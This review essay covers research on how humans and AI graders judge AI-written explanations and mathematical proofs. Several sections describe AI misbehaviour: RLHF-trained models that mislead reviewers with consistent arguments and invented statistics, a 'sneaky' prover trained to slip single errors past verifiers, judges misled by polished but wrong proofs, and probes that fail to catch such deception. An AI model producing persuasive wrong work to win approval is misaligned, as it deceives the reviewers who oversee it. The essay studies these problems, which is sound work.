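An explanation can make an error seem more acceptable even to people who recognize the error. Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, showed 349 people handwritten digits with the labels an image classifier had given them. One group also saw the three training images that best accounted for each label. For a 6 that the classifier had labelled 0, these were zeros that looked like sixes. The other group saw three unrelated digits, so both groups saw the same number of images.

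Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each label was correct. Ratings of wrong labels averaged 1.82 with an explanation and 1.62 without in the first experiment, and 1.40 and 1.24 in the second, differences of about 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations. The explanations made no reliable difference to ratings of correct labels, which were already close to 5.

All four averages are below 2, so most people still rejected the errors. Ford and colleagues think the ratings rose because the examples showed the classifier working consistently from confusing training images. If so, some participants may have used the scale to say that a mistake was understandable. Explanations might have a larger effect on reviewers of long proofs, who can't see the right answer at a glance, but an experiment with digits can't show that.

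The explanations in this experiment also had relevant content, so testing whether the mere presence of text matters requires a placebo, a text that looks like an explanation but gives no useful information. *Quality Without Usefulness* included one and used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in place of human readers. In five experiments, the two models judged predictions of a household's weekly electricity use. Written explanations did not improve their accuracy on any task but raised their stated confidence. Judging by the placebo control, the rise came from the presence of text rather than its content. Explanations also made the models less likely to notice when a prediction was unreliable because its input was unlike the training data.

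In one of the experiments, most of the rise in confidence came with numerical data rather than a written explanation. The judges estimated the size of a prediction's error by choosing one of four categories. Their average confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.81 out of 5 when they received data about the prediction and the forecasting model, and then to 3.92 when they also received an explanation. The second increase was not statistically significant. Accuracy was 42% before the explanation and 39% after it, while always choosing "medium" would have been right 48% of the time. So the judges had little idea of the answer in any condition, and more material of any kind seems to have made them surer.

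The paper cites two 2025 studies of people by Shymanski and colleagues, in which participants were as satisfied with placebo explanations as with useful ones. Developers often measure satisfaction to decide whether an explanation is good, though being satisfied with an explanation is not the same as believing it.

### Length and confident wording

A longer explanation gives readers more reasons to agree, and readers who can't assess those reasons may still be swayed by how many there are. Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested length separately from tone in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They asked 179 people how likely it was that a model had answered academic or trivia questions correctly. Each answer came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or a bare statement such as "I am sure that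 the answer is [A]."

People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with bare statements. But the extra text did not help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The paper's formula gives no credit for ties, so both figures may be slightly too low.

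Most participants did not know enough to check the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right 39% of the time. Length may matter less to a reader who can check the content. But First Proof's referees found that the extra length in AI-written proofs often covers routine steps.

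The researchers also varied how sure the explanations sounded. Explanations that began "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, "I am somewhat sure" raised it, and "I am sure" raised it further. Responding to such phrases makes sense if they help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but a model's ordinary prose helps little. The probabilities that the models internally assigned to their answers separated right from wrong with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' default explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60.

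This suggests making the wording match the model's internal confidence. The researchers simulated this by keeping only those ratings they had already collected in which an unsure explanation went with a low probability, or a sure one with a high probability. In this subset, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. People's own answers did not become more accurate, perhaps because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not reveal the right one. The method also needs an informative probability. A model can supply one for a choice between four options, but it is less clear what number to use for a 40-page proof with one shaky lemma.

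### Polished mathematics

In mathematics, readers often treat good writing as a sign of competence. Tao has remarked that AI has broken this signal. To see how, suppose that half of all submitted proofs are correct, and that 80% of the correct proofs and 20% of the incorrect ones are well written. A well-written proof then has an 80% chance of being correct. If AI writes every proof well, that chance falls to 50%, and a referee who still assumes 80% is 30 percentage points too confident.

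The change doesn't necessarily make referees worse at finding errors, but it removes an easy way to decide where to look for them. Tao also told Live Science that AI systems will "cheat like crazy" to reach their goal. For example, a proof can include a fluent paragraph that assumes the conclusion.

Wrong mathematics can also be useful, which makes it easier to think well of it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (Collins, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), participants ranging from undergraduates to professors used three OpenAI models to help prove undergraduate-level theorems, and rated each reply from 0 to 6 for correctness and for helpfulness. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.83 over the 261 interactions in the dataset, but some replies scored much higher on one than on the other. One participant found "multiple critical maths errors" in a GPT-4 reply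 and still rated it somewhat useful, because it had the structure of a correct proof and named the theorem the proof needed.

That participant noticed the errors and valued the reply anyway, so they were not misled. It is more worrying that some people who had said beforehand that they were not confident of solving the problem alone rated incorrect replies as completely correct. They may have taken help from a wrong reply without knowing it. Because each participant supplied both ratings, a reply that seemed helpful may also have received a higher score for correctness, which would inflate the correlation. Collins and colleagues suggest having outside reviewers read the conversations and check the correctness ratings.

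The models in this study are several generations old, so their frequent algebra mistakes are weak evidence about current systems. The participants' difficulty is more likely to persist. Asking a model whether it was sure could not replace checking its answer. In one case study, GPT-4 apologised for a correct answer, and a reviewer who took the apology as an admission of error would have wrongly rejected it.

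### Prior belief and readiness to accept

People who already believe a conclusion have less reason to search an argument for gaps. This may have happened in the disease-risk study by Xuan and colleagues, where participants could have relied on general knowledge. In earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, cited in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people also approved flawed replies that were sycophantic, meaning that the model told them what they seemed to want to hear.

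A reader with no opinion on a question may still accept the answer offered. In *QED*, Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) asked 354 people to judge a question-answering system's answers to factual questions, with the source passage in view. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants knew the system was wrong about half the time, but they still marked about 71% of its answers as correct.

Lamm and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Most participants probably had no prior view on questions such as how many seats a stadium has, so it may be closer to a habit of accepting whatever answer is on the page. The wrong answers were also hard to detect because they were errors a strong system had made. Knowing the overall error rate did not correct the habit, perhaps because participants could not tell which half of the answers to doubt.

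### Knowing that a text is by AI

Labeling a text as AI-written could make reviewers trust it more or less. Collins and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which people rely on an output because a machine produced it. Ford and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to lose patience with an automated system after it makes even a few errors. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what reviewers know about the system's record.

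In the digit experiments, people trusted the classifier much less when 30% of the labels they saw were wrong than when 3% were, but raising the share to 60% made little further difference. The explanations did not restore this trust, although they made individual errors look slightly better. So a reviewer can think poorly of a system and still judge one of its outputs too leniently. People who saw more errors also rated each error as slightly more correct. With 3% errors, though, each participant saw only about one wrong label, so that comparison may depend on which mistakes they happened to see.

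These studies do not isolate the effect of telling reviewers that AI produced the work, because everyone in them knew they were judging an AI system. An experiment could test this effect by giving two groups of referees the same proof and telling only one group that AI wrote it. The referees would have to be unable to guess the author from the style, which may be difficult to ensure with AI-written mathematics.

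### Training on human approval

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the raters favour confident or agreeable answers, the reward model learns to give those answers high scores, and the language model learns to write them. Correcting an error that raters can't spot doesn't raise the score, but making an error harder to spot may raise it.

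Wen and colleagues tested whether this kind of training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

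For the questions, the researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model built for the task and another with a general one. For the programs, they had too few human ratings to build a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. They chose this rule because their reviewers also relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
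|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely rose. In the first case, reviewers ended up wrong more than half the time. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions cannot explain the increase. Reduced effort does not explain it either, since reviewers spent slightly longer on programs written after training and ran slightly more tests.

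The training seems to have removed signs that reviewers used to find errors. Before training, the model's argument for a wrong answer sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One reviewer accepted a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", although the model had made the statistics up. Incorrect programs became harder to read and sometimes passed every test a reviewer wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests and the earlier model's passed 58%, but the earlier program was tidier and its fault was easier to find.

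Reviewers also became more confident in their mistakes. After the models' training, reviewers accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence and more wrong programs with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues warn against reading these figures as probabilities, because the payment scheme deliberately discouraged reviewers from saying 50%.

### The dispute over the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training setup may have caused much of this effect. The code cut each passage to a small fraction of its length before giving it to the model. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was given no passage, so it could score an argument only by how it sounded, and the model being trained could learn to be persuasive but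 not to be right.

They repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but again shortened its passages and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance. It didn't fall as the reward rose, though, whereas it had fallen when they reran the original setup. The result therefore depended partly on which language model they used.

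The original team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They said that many companies also shorten long texts because they lack the computing power to train on them. They also said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. The reply is reasonable about the reward model, since human raters often lack that time. It is less convincing about the shortened passages, because the 2024 paper presented its setup as standard practice and did not mention that passages were shortened.

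The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models mislead people, but not the measurements of how reviewers judged the answers. Reviewers had the full passage and still accepted more wrong answers from the model after it was trained. So a model rewarded by a judge that cannot check its claims can learn to write arguments that also mislead people who could check them but are short of time. AI-written proofs could become misleading in the same way if developers rewarded models for satisfying graders who could not follow every step.

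Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so it is unclear whether the answers their corrected model still got wrong, 28% of the total, became more convincing. They also reran only one of the three cases. In the programming case, they found that the experiment's code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which could have encouraged dense programs, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there. They still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

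Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading outputs without relying on readers, using a probe, which is a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. Their probe did little better than chance on the models trained for approval. A method that detects deliberately trained deception may therefore miss errors that have become persuasive as a side effect of training.

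Directly rewarding correctness worked better. Models trained this way became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled reviewers far less often. Developers can use this method only where they already know the right answers.

### Explanations that a reader can check

If the mere presence of an explanation persuades readers, a better explanation should give them something to check. Lamm and colleagues showed one group only the system's answer, highlighted in the passage. A second group also saw the sentence that supposedly supported the answer. A third group saw all of this, plus which phrases in the question and the sentence were meant to refer to the same thing. If a question asks about a film and the supporting sentence is about the novel, the third group can see that the system wrongly matched the two.

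| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 90% | about 55% |
| Answer and supporting sentence | 92% | 53% |
| Answer, sentence and linked phrases | 91% | 50% |

The fullest explanation reduced the share of wrong answers that people accepted by about five percentage points, but they still accepted half of the wrong answers. The test was also an ideal case, because the researchers wrote the explanations by hand to imitate a system that reasons this way. A real system might link the wrong phrases, or produce links that have nothing to do with how it found the answer.

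Even this small gain may mean only that people became stricter, not that they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Lamm and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allowed for some participants being stricter and some questions harder than others. In that model, the linked phrases lowered the odds of accepting wrong and right answers by the same proportion (0.25 on a logarithmic scale). The simple percentages look better, since acceptance of correct answers did not fall, and it is unclear from the study which description is right.

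### Arguments for both sides

A one-sided argument contains only the evidence its author chose to include. Showing readers a case for each side should help, because each can expose what the other leaves out. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared several aids for people judging whether claims were true. Some participants read retrieved source passages, some a model's explanation, and some contrastive explanations, which argue both that the claim is true and that it is false.

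People who read contrastive explanations, which argue both sides, were less confident in their wrong judgments than people who read retrieved passages. But they were also less confident in their correct judgments, as were people who read a single explanation. Contrastive explanations therefore made readers less confident overall, which reduces overconfidence but does not necessarily make confidence a better indicator of correctness. Participants given supporting material were overconfident when they were wrong, with average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

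In a debate, two people or models argue for different answers, and may respond to each other, before a judge decides. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) summarises the mixed results on whether debate helps judges. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates between people did not make judges with little time more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped human judges more than consultancy, in which the judge hears from one adviser who argues for the right answer only half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debaters trained only to be persuasive could still help non-expert judges, both human and AI.

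The last result seems to conflict with the experiments on approval, where persuasiveness did harm. A likely reason is that a debater faces an opponent who gains by exposing false claims, while a model trained only on approval does not. The debates were mostly about passages that the debaters had read and the judge had not, so much of the evidence was quotations that a program could verify. In a dispute about a proof, however, everyone, including the judge, can see the whole text, and the question is whether a step follows. A debater who is right about the step may still fail to convince a less able judge.

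### Written critiques

A critique points to specific problems in a text, so a reviewer can check those steps instead of the whole argument. It may help even if the critic could not have written a correct version, because finding a fault is often easier than avoiding one. Critiques should be most useful for errors like those referees found in AI-written proofs, such as a cited theorem that does not exist.

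There is limited direct evidence on whether model critiques help people review proofs. The judges for the Open Proof Corpus thought that a model's list of possible problems helped them, but the researchers did not randomly assign some judges to work without it. Wen and colleagues complain that most studies of such aids do not test them on subtle, misleading errors, where reviewers most need help. A fair test would include wrong proofs that reviewers had previously accepted, and correct proofs to measure how often a critique leads reviewers to reject a sound argument.

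### Training models to write checkable solutions

The aids described so far try to help the reader without changing the text. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained a model to write solutions that a weaker reader could check, using school-level arithmetic problems with known answers. When they rewarded a model only for getting the right answer, its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became mostly unintelligible, although the answers were usually right. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. So rewarding only correctness, which made wrong outputs less misleading in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, can also make solutions harder to check.

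Their alternative is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The aim is a prover whose solutions satisfy two conditions:

$$\text{Completeness:}\quad c(x,\pi(x)) = v(x,\pi(x)) = 1 \ \text{ for every problem } x$$

$$\text{Soundness:}\quad c(x,\pi'(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x,\pi'(x)) = 0 \ \text{ for every } x \text{ and every prover } \pi' \text{ of the same kind}$$

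Here *π* is the prover, *c* is 1 if a solution is correct and 0 otherwise, and *v* is the verifier's score. Completeness means the prover always gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means no similar prover can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution. Neural networks will not meet either condition perfectly, so the researchers aimed for approximate versions.

In each round of training, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The prover then learns two roles, and its instructions tell it which to play. It is rewarded most for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect ones in the sneaky role. In the next round, a fresh verifier trains on solutions that include these deceptive ones. Confident style should then become a poor guide to correctness, so the verifier has to rely on the steps,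 and the helpful prover has to write steps that a weak reader can follow.

Over the rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool. People also judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly, although the training never involved human readers. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often, but still less often than those of the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

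The training also produced a model that was good at writing misleading solutions. Its early mistakes were obvious, but later it often made a mistake in only one place, such as translating a sentence into the wrong equation, with sound working around it. In a pilot study, people caught fewer of these errors as training went on, though the researchers say the pilot had design flaws. The misleading solutions could be useful for training critics or testing reviewers, because they are convincing but known to be wrong.

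The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to judge. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both cases.

Research proofs would be harder to train on. In this experiment, a program marked a solution correct if its final answer matched the known one, even if the reasoning was bad. A proof has no such answer to check, so reviewers have to judge the reasoning itself. Training on proofs would need another source of correct verdicts, and if those came from graders who make mistakes, the prover could learn to exploit the mistakes.

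Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid the legibility tax by first finding a solution in whatever way is most effective, then writing a version for a weaker reader to check. This suits mathematics, because a proof need not record how anyone found it. But an interpretability explanation that differed from the model's actual reasoning would be unfaithful, even if it were clear and checkable.

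## Can AI models grade proofs reliably?

Experts can't referee all the proofs that AI systems now produce, so researchers increasingly use AI models as judges. Dekoninck and colleagues paid $118 to have GPT-5 grade 292 competition proofs, about 40 cents each. Its verdicts matched human judges' verdicts on about nine proofs in ten. On university-level mathematics, however, a newer OpenAI model passed more than a third of the proofs that experts had failed.

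### From a proof to a score

A model judge receives a prompt with the problem, the proof and grading instructions. The prompt may also include a reference solution (a proof known to be correct) and a marking scheme, which divides the points among the steps. The judge returns either a pass/fail verdict or a score, often on the 0 to 7 scale of mathematical olympiads, where 7 means a complete proof.

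One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. Its marking scheme gives one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two points for each of three later steps. A proof with a flawed final lemma can earn at most five points, and one that only checks examples earns none.

A judge can give the same proof different scores on different runs, so researchers often run the judge several times and take the mean, median or majority verdict.

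### Grading with and without a marking scheme

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) measured how much this extra material helps. Its dataset, ProofBench, contains 435 proofs that Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 145 competition problems. Five experts scored the proofs from 0 to 7. When more than one expert graded a proof, their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

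The table shows how closely OpenAI's o3 matched the experts' scores when it received different material along with the problem and the proof.

| Extra material | Average error (points) | Within one point of experts | Average over-scoring (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 49.5% | 0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 65.3% | 0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 72.8% | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | 76.5% | −0.01 |
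| Both, median of five runs | 0.93 | 77.7% | 0.01 |

The last row describes ProofGrader, the judge that Ma and colleagues recommend. The marking scheme helped all six models they tested more than the reference solution did. Adding the reference solution to the marking scheme improved o3 but made the other five slightly less accurate.

Without help, o3 was worst at telling weak proofs from strong ones. It scored weak proofs (those scored 0 to 2) an average of 1.7 points higher than it did with both aids, and strong proofs (5 to 7) 0.8 points lower. These figures compare o3's unaided scores with its aided scores rather than with the experts' scores. But o3 had almost no average bias with both aids, so the 1.7 points probably reflect real over-scoring.

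Ma and colleagues also read the 20 proofs for which the two versions' grades differed most, by at least four points. Of these proofs, 80% had a sophisticated presentation but a fundamental logical error. For one problem from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, o3 without help described the proof as "essentially correct" and gave it 7. With both aids, it identified an inequality that fails in some cases and gave the proof 1.

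ProofGrader agrees with the experts partly because both used the same marking schemes, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme for each problem, its average error rose from 0.96 to between 1.16 and 1.20. The experts could also look at an AI-generated judgment before choosing a score, which may have brought their scores closer to a model's.

ProofGrader over-scored 10.8% of proofs by more than a point and under-scored 12.2%, but these errors largely cancel out in its near-zero average bias. Some of the over-scored proofs followed the structure of the marking scheme but made a false central claim. Others used an elaborate framework without checking that it applied. ProofGrader also tended to treat fatal errors as missing details. In one proof, DeepSeek-R1 claimed that an expression was never negative. Simple counterexamples refute this claim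 and invalidate the whole argument, but ProofGrader still gave partial credit.

When ProofGrader scored a proof too low, the reason often had more to do with presentation. Models sometimes try a wrong approach, abandon it and then write a correct proof. The experts graded the final argument, but ProofGrader also counted the abandoned attempt and could give a correct proof almost no points. It also sometimes deducted points twice for one flaw, or treated a mislabelled point in a geometry proof as if it invalidated everything that followed.

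### Partial credit and pass/fail verdicts

Models seem to be worse at judging how much of a proof is right than at judging whether it is complete. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro score two sets of olympiad proofs in a single step, without reference solutions. Its average error was 1.76 points on one set and 2.32 on the other. Giving every proof the average score would have produced smaller errors of 1.68 and 1.87 points.

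The judge's scores still ranked the proofs moderately well, correlating at 0.60 and 0.67 with human scores, so its discrimination was better than its calibration. Most of its errors came from giving too much credit to proofs that deserved between 0 and 4. It was more accurate on nearly complete proofs, and Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that it would have done well at separating correct proofs from the rest.

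To improve partial credit, they divided the grading into five steps, with a separate model call for each:

1. Group the known solutions to the problem by approach.
2. Find the group most similar to the submitted proof.
3. Break that solution into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. Divide seven points among them.
5. Look for errors in the submitted proof, including contradictions with the known solution, and assign a score.

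Mahdavi and colleagues report that this workflow matched human grades more closely than single-step grading did. The workflow can handle different approaches, but only if someone has already published a solution of the relevant kind, which may not exist for a new theorem.

Grading in more steps does not help every AI judge. Ma and colleagues had the judge first decide whether a proof was correct and list its errors, then give a score. This reduced the average scoring error of the weaker o4-mini from 1.37 to 1.25 points but raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.07.

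Dekoninck and colleagues asked models only for pass/fail verdicts. On 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 agreed with the human label 89.3% of the time, and the majority verdict of five runs agreed 90.8% of the time. Two human judges agreed with each other at a similar rate, 90.4%, and the researchers conclude that models are human-level judges. The comparison is fair in one respect, because both figures measure agreement with a fallible person. If people and GPT-5 make mistakes independently, GPT-5 would be right about 94% of the time, slightly less often than a single person.

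Only 36% of these proofs were correct, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 64%. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%. Training a small model on human verdicts from the same corpus raised its accuracy from 70.7% to 83.8%, although the trained model did less well on proofs from other sources.

Reference solutions helped a lot with partial credit but made little difference to pass/fail verdicts. They changed accuracy by less than five percentage points for all eight judges tested and lowered it for four. This is probably because a judge can reject a proof after finding one fatal error, whereas to give partial credit it must also determine how much of a full solution the remaining steps provide, which it may not be able to do without a reference solution.

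### Harder mathematics

Pass/fail grading looks less reliable beyond school competitions. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI judges on more than 1,300 AI-written proofs of 272 problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Forty-eight people with doctoral-level training graded the proofs from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass.

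The table gives results for three judges. Gonzalez and colleagues report all the figures except the 8.7% and 2.5% in the last column, which are calculated from the others.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Failing proofs passed | Passing proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2.5% |

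DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is closest to the experts', but only because it rejected many good proofs as well as passing many bad ones. A similar pass rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge agrees with experts on individual proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge overall, gave the same verdict as the experts on about 82% of proofs.

A nearly correct proof with one small, isolated error scores 0.75, which counts as a fail, so some of the 38% may reflect disagreement about how serious an error was. But Gonzalez and colleagues report that judges often gave partial credit for persuasive structure where experts penalised missing assumptions or broken logic.

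The usefulness of a pass also depends on how many of the proofs are good. In this collection, the experts had also passed about 83% of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed. If only 10% of the proofs had been good and its error rates had stayed the same, that figure would have been 21%. Most passes would then be mistakes for a developer who uses the judge on very hard problems, where most attempts fail.

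Judges can be too lenient in one field and too harsh in another. DeepSeek-V3 over-scored proofs by 0.20 in the field where it was most lenient but under-scored them by 0.14 in complex analysis. Gonzalez and colleagues think experts let proofs in complex analysis skip standard steps, while the judges took off points for the omissions. In combinatorics, where proofs often need a new construction, Llama 4 Maverick over-scored them by 0.36.

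They also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter marking scheme that penalised advanced theorems used without derivation. Its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the original scheme and 0.67 under the stricter one. The researchers conclude that better instructions will do little to improve judges. GPT-5.2 Pro had a detailed scheme in both conditions, so the experiment did not test judging without one, and its result is consistent with the large benefit of marking schemes in ProofBench.

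The grading procedure may have contributed to the leniency. Each judge had to return a score first and justify it only when prompted again. A model that does not reason before it answers would have had to score the proof without working through it. Because the justification came afterward, it may be plausible without being a faithful account of how the judge reached the score.

*GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) compared grades from GPT-4o, already an old model, with those from three experienced human graders on five AI models' answers to 11 graduate-level proof problems in graph theory. When the models answered without special instructions, agreement between two human graders averaged a kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.50 between a human grader and GPT-4o. When the models were told to reason step by step, the averages were 0.61 and 0.57, so the human graders agreed with GPT-4o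 nearly as well as with one another.

GPT-4o and the graders passed nearly the same share of GPT-5's answers, 82% and 81%. They differed most on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers, which averaged 7,611 words when it reasoned step by step. GPT-4o passed none of these, while the graders passed 18%. GPT-4o was more lenient than the graders on Mistral Large 3, passing 27% of its answers against their 12%. These differences show that a judge can be too strict or too lenient, but 11 problems are too few to show how often, since 27% is only three answers.

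The newest judges in these experiments, including GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, are older than GPT-6 Astra, which took part in First Proof's third batch. Current models may well be better judges, but progress has been uneven. GPT-5 was far more accurate than GPT-4.1 in the Open Proof Corpus, but in ProofBench its grades were no closer to the experts' grades than o3's were.

Better models also write proofs that are harder to grade. On proofs by two small models, ProofGrader's average error was 0.43 points, less than half its error on the stronger models' proofs. About 70% of the small models' proofs earned no points, which made them easy to score. An old error rate may therefore overstate a new judge's errors on old proofs but understate them on new ones.

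### Errors that people miss

When a person and a model disagree on a grade, the model isn't always wrong. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, studied 30 student answers to a difficult five-part proof question in an undergraduate course. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and a system built on o3-mini graded each answer. In that system, two copies of the model each proposed a grade and a third chose between them.

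The two assistants gave the solution's quality the same grade 86.7% of the time. The model agreed with the graduate assistants 67.3% of the time and with the undergraduates 62.7%. On the last part of the question, the assistants agreed on 93.3% of answers, but the model agreed with each group on only 33.3%.

When the two assistants disagreed, it was often because one had missed an error. When the model disagreed with an assistant, it had often found a real mistake but penalised it too heavily. It also demanded steps that the course allowed students to skip, and sometimes marked down an approach because it differed from the instructor's solution.

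This suggests using a model to find possible errors and leaving the grade to a person. Thirteen other teaching assistants ranked written feedback on the same answers without knowing who wrote it. In the 81 cases with feedback from all three graders, they ranked the model's first in 28, the graduate assistants' in 25 and the undergraduates' in 15. In the other 13, they would have preferred to write their own. They found the model's comments most useful for answers with major errors and too long for answers that were mostly correct.

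The study used student work from a single course. It reports qualitatively that the model caught errors both assistants had missed, but not how many. Still, this finding shows that a judge's agreement with people can understate its ability to find errors.

### Confidence and repeated runs

These experiments recorded scores and verdicts, not probabilities, so they don't show whether a judge that is 90% sure of a verdict is right 90% of the time. One reason not to assume so is that in the electricity experiments described above, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 became more confident when they received explanations, but not more accurate. Models also rarely express doubt about proofs they write. Dekoninck and colleagues examined more than 1,700 incorrect proofs and found only 114 in which the model admitted that it could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of those.

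Agreement across repeated runs might seem a better sign of correctness. If five runs made mistakes independently, each with probability *e*, the majority would be wrong with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}e^k(1-e)^{5-k}$$

In a single run, GPT-5 disagreed with the human label on 10.7% of proofs. If these disagreements were independent across runs, the majority verdict would disagree on about 1% of proofs, but it disagreed on 9.2%. Most of the disagreement therefore recurred from run to run, so a majority verdict is only slightly more trustworthy than a single one. Some of the recurring disagreements may come from errors in the human labels, which more runs would not remove.

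The results for ProofGrader are similar. Averaging five runs reduced its root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, from 1.27 to 1.17 points. Five independent, unbiased runs would have reduced it to about 0.57. Averaging reduces the random variation in a judge's scores but not the mistakes it makes every time.

A unanimous verdict may still be more reliable than a 3–2 split, but the published averages do not separate the two. A split shows that the judge grades that proof inconsistently, which is a good reason to ask an expert to read it.

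### Judges from the same family

If a judge repeats its mistakes across runs, it may also repeat them when grading a proof by the same model or a close relative. A model may use a false lemma because of its training, and a judge with similar training may accept it. A judge is also likely to struggle to grade proofs for problems it can't solve. On problems where o3's own proofs scored 2 or less, o3 graded proofs 1.4 points higher on average without a reference solution and marking scheme than with them.

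Ma and colleagues compared three judges on ProofBench, and each was least accurate on proofs by its own model family. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average error of 1.62 points on its own proofs and about 1.2 on the others. In the Open Proof Corpus, three of four judges did worst on their own proofs. For example, o3 graded 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 83.1% of all proofs. Qwen3 was the exception, grading 84.4% of its own proofs correctly and 81.8% of all proofs.

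These results could arise simply because some models write proofs that are hard for anyone to grade. That does not seem to explain o3's difficulty in ProofBench, because DeepSeek-R1 graded o3's proofs more accurately than it graded any others.

Gonzalez and colleagues, however, found almost no tendency for judges to favour proofs from their own model family. After they accounted for proof quality and each judge's general strictness, the effect of a shared family ranged from −0.014 to 0.033 on the 0-to-1 scale. But a judge can be less accurate on its own proofs without being more generous to them. In ProofBench, o3 made its largest errors on its own proofs, yet it under-scored them by 0.37 points on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro over-scored its own by 1.42 points.

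A test for favouritism can miss errors that the judge and the model that wrote the proof both fail to notice. Using a judge from another model family should help, but it may still miss the same errors, since different models sometimes take the same faulty shortcut.

### Writing proofs to satisfy a judge

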